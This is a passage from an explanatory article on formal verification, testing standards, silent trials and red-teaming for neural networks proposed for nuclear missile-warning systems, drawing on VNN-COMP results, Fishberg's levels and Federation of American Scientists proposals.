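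Both readings then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so neither ReLU term can exceed 0.2. Adding the two highest values gives an upper bound on the score of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is above zero and so proves nothing. This bound is too high because the brightness cannot rise and fall at the same time. The verifier therefore considers two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second term is zero and the score is at most 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If b is larger, the first term is zero and the same limit applies.

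The verifier has now proved that no allowed combination of noise values can turn "no launch" into "launch", including the infinitely many that nobody would test. If the noise could reach 0.2, readings of 0.7 and 0.3 would give a score of 0.1, and the verifier would return those readings as a counterexample.

A guarantee from randomised smoothing holds only with high probability, but the computation needed for an exact proof grows quickly. Each ReLU unit that noise could switch on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 30 such units can produce about a billion cases. Modern verifiers avoid most of this splitting into cases by calculating tighter bounds.

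### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

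The tools did best on small networks with a few numerical inputs. One set of 186 questions concerns networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 units. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools each answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. The Space Force's filter uses dozens of features for each track, so it may be more like these networks than an image classifier is.

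Large networks and images are harder to check. The two best tools answered 20 of 21 questions about image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), but only five of those networks' inputs could vary. The largest network entered was an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The biggest language models are thousands of times larger. The winner answered 38 of 60 deliberately difficult questions about small photographs.

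Training a network so that proofs succeed can also reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort photographs into ten classes. One trained to withstand changes of just under 1% in each pixel's brightness classified 84% of undisturbed photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer stable for 66%. The equivalent network for changes of about 3% classified 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%. Guarantees about noise would not justify using a warning system that misread more ordinary tracks.

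Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as wrong or missing a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up had none, but its developers had used an AI coding assistant to write it in two months, which would probably worry a nuclear safety board. The organisers' long-term remedy is to make each tool produce a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

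Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold in practice. Many verifiers treat calculations as exact, but computers round their results. An input very close to the boundary between two answers can therefore get a different answer on another machine. For a warning system, engineers would have to do the proof for the exact software and hardware in use.

### "Launch" can be stated only in part, "attack" not at all

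Engineers could specify several useful properties for a missile detector. For example, a track that stays slower than an airliner must never count as a missile, and a filter must never hide a track whose speed, altitude and burn time all fall within the range of known missiles. Tools can already check properties of this type for some sensor networks. In the 2026 competition, seven tools answered all 62 questions about networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and some of those questions were likewise about whether certain readings always lead to an estimate within a given range.

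To prove that a neural network behaves correctly under some condition, engineers must define that condition in the numbers the network receives. Neural networks are used to detect launches because nobody can write down which arrangements of 10,000 pixels show one. Engineers therefore start from a recorded image that people have already labelled and prove that small changes to it do not change the network's answer. The proof does not apply to a new kind of reflection, and its value depends on the label being correct.

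An "attack" classification is even harder to verify because the sensor data may not distinguish an attack from a harmless launch. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 and an American missile on the same path could have produced nearly the same radar track. A verifier could have proved that small changes to the input would not alter a network's classification of that track, but the proof would not have shown who launched the rocket or why.

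Fishberg makes the best-developed case for formal verification in nuclear systems. He compares it to bridge design. Engineers state the load a bridge must carry and calculate from a model of the materials that the bridge will carry it, rather than adding trucks until it collapses. They then inspect the bridge to make sure the model still applies. With formal verification, if a self-driving car needs a new sensor, engineers can check that the sensor meets the assumptions in the proof instead of repeating a billion hours of driving.

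He sorts nuclear uses of AI into six levels. Level 0 is the threshold-based software that has detected launches since the Cold War. Level 1 adds machine learning to numerical sensor data, and is the only level where he expects verification to give strong guarantees. Level 2 covers systems that summarise many sources, such as the fusion engine the Defense Innovation Unit has requested. At that level and above, nobody can prove that a system's summaries are fair or accurate, because nobody can define exactly what a fair or accurate summary is.

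Fishberg's boundary makes sense, but it is somewhat generous to level 1. His example of a provable requirement is that a car must stay three metres from a pedestrian. Distance can be measured directly, whereas whether a hot spot is a missile is the very judgement the network exists to make. Verification at level 1 can therefore usefully rule out particular mistakes, but it cannot establish the overall error rate. Fishberg acknowledges that a proof is only as good as its model and requirements, and that many questions about certifying neural networks remain open.

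### Who would test, and who could refuse

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes three kinds of test. The first measures how often a model invents or misreports information, using data like the data it would handle in service, which may be highly classified. The second has real operators use the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. In the third, a red team (a group that plays the enemy) attacks both the system and its operators using a range of known methods.

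US Strategic Command, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration (which maintains the warheads) would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the digital office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments that approves requirements and trade-offs.

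The tests are well chosen, but the memo does not set a maximum acceptable error rate or give anyone the power to reject a system that fails. Strategic Command would help write the rules, help apply them and then use the product. It belongs in the process because it knows the job better than anyone, but a command that needs a new tool is badly placed to reject it. Fishberg does not name a testing body or give anyone a veto either.

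The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable added false alarms and model drift (a gradual change in performance over time) to the list of things to test. It expected a much higher threshold for nuclear systems than for other software, but gave no figure.

Existing nuclear doctrine contains no usable figure for reliability. Hays explains that American nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, with "no margin for error". That is a reasonable goal for locks and launch codes, but no finite test can show that an error rate is zero. A workable standard would state a rate that testers can check, such as fewer than one serious false alarm a year, and name an office outside the chain of command with the power to stop a system that has not met it. Three alarm-free years would be enough to show that rate. A government that wanted a lower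 rate would need physical arguments or proofs as well as tests.

### Silent trials, limited jobs and red teams

Running the AI silently beside the existing system is probably the best test available. The model receives live data from the real sensors and records its answers, which investigators later compare with what happened. Nobody acts on the answers, so mistakes do no harm. A silent trial also exposes faults in the connections between systems that a laboratory test would miss. The test-ban organisation's long parallel run of NET-VISA was similar, although its analysts used the results.

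A year of running the model without showing its answers to the crew would cover about 78,000 possible missile events. If the model never mistook a false track for a missile, its rate of this error would be below about 1 in 26,000. But the year would include only about 60 real launches, so even a perfect record would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 5%. The trial also would not test wartime conditions or the crew, whose habits change once the model's answers appear on their screens.

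Another route is to give AI jobs in which mistakes do less harm. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with maintenance, logistics, the search for software vulnerabilities and the detection of anomalies. A model that looks for failing sensors can be wrong once a week and still be useful, and technicians will quickly discover its mistakes. But if it wrongly marked a satellite as faulty just before a real launch, the crew might dismiss the satellite's warning. Advisory systems are not necessarily low-risk either, because people may follow their advice without checking it.

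People also tend to give successful tools new tasks. The Federation wants "firebreaks" that would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a tool approved for support work is used closer to a decision. For example, a software update alone should not allow a filter approved for sorting tracks to start supplying probabilities to NORAD's crew.

Independent red teams look for the worst case instead of measuring average performance. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but 300 failed attempts do not show that fewer than 1% of enemy attacks would succeed, because the red team's ideas are not a random sample of an enemy's. A red team's value depends on its skill and on whether it would suffer for embarrassing the programme, so it should not work for the supplier or the command that wants the system.

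### Testing in secret

The verification competition's organisers publish the questions, results and scoring programs, so anyone can look for errors. Missile warning systems cannot be checked this openly, because an enemy who had the network could search for inputs that fool it. Even a list of the network's failures would help an enemy.

Secrecy also makes it hard to assess official claims, such as those the Space Force makes about its false-track filter. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that policymakers often don't understand what current models can do, and that AI developers often don't understand how nuclear operations work. Secrecy keeps this knowledge gap open, and the Federation proposes new secure channels through which operators, evaluators, developers and the national laboratories can work together.

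Outsiders with security clearances could do most of the checking. A national laboratory could hold recordings that the supplier never sees and run the final test. The government could then publish the method, the required error rate, the number of real launches in the test and whether the system passed. An enemy would not learn from this which signals fool the detector, but the government might reasonably keep the exact miss rate secret.

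### Did older warning software do any better?

Supporters of AI can object that this is a double standard. Nobody proved that the older warning software gave false alarms on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, and the system as a whole gave them far more often than that in 1979 and 1980. If governments had insisted on 82 years without a false alarm, they would have no warning system. Fishberg points out that Cold War detection software would count as AI under the broad definition in American law.

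This is a strong objection to demanding perfection. It is fairer to ask whether the system makes fewer serious errors with the new model than without it, and a silent trial can partly answer that. But the objection does not justify adding a new source of error to a system that already has several. The older software has also been used for decades, and Fishberg considers it the best understood of his six levels.

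Critics of AI reply that the older software failed in ways engineers could trace. Engineers found the chip that caused the alarms of June 1980 and could explain why the same fault would not mislead the command posts again, but they never reproduced the exact fault of November 1979.

A neural network can be easier to investigate in one respect, because engineers who have saved the input and the exact version of the model can normally run it again and get the same wrong answer, which NORAD could not do in 1979. Correcting the error can be difficult because its cause may be spread over millions of weights, with no single faulty line or part to replace. Engineers usually retrain the network on new examples, which can change its answers to other inputs in ways they did not intend.

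Replacing the chip left the rest of the warning system unchanged, but retraining a detector creates a new one, whose record of alarm-free days starts from zero.
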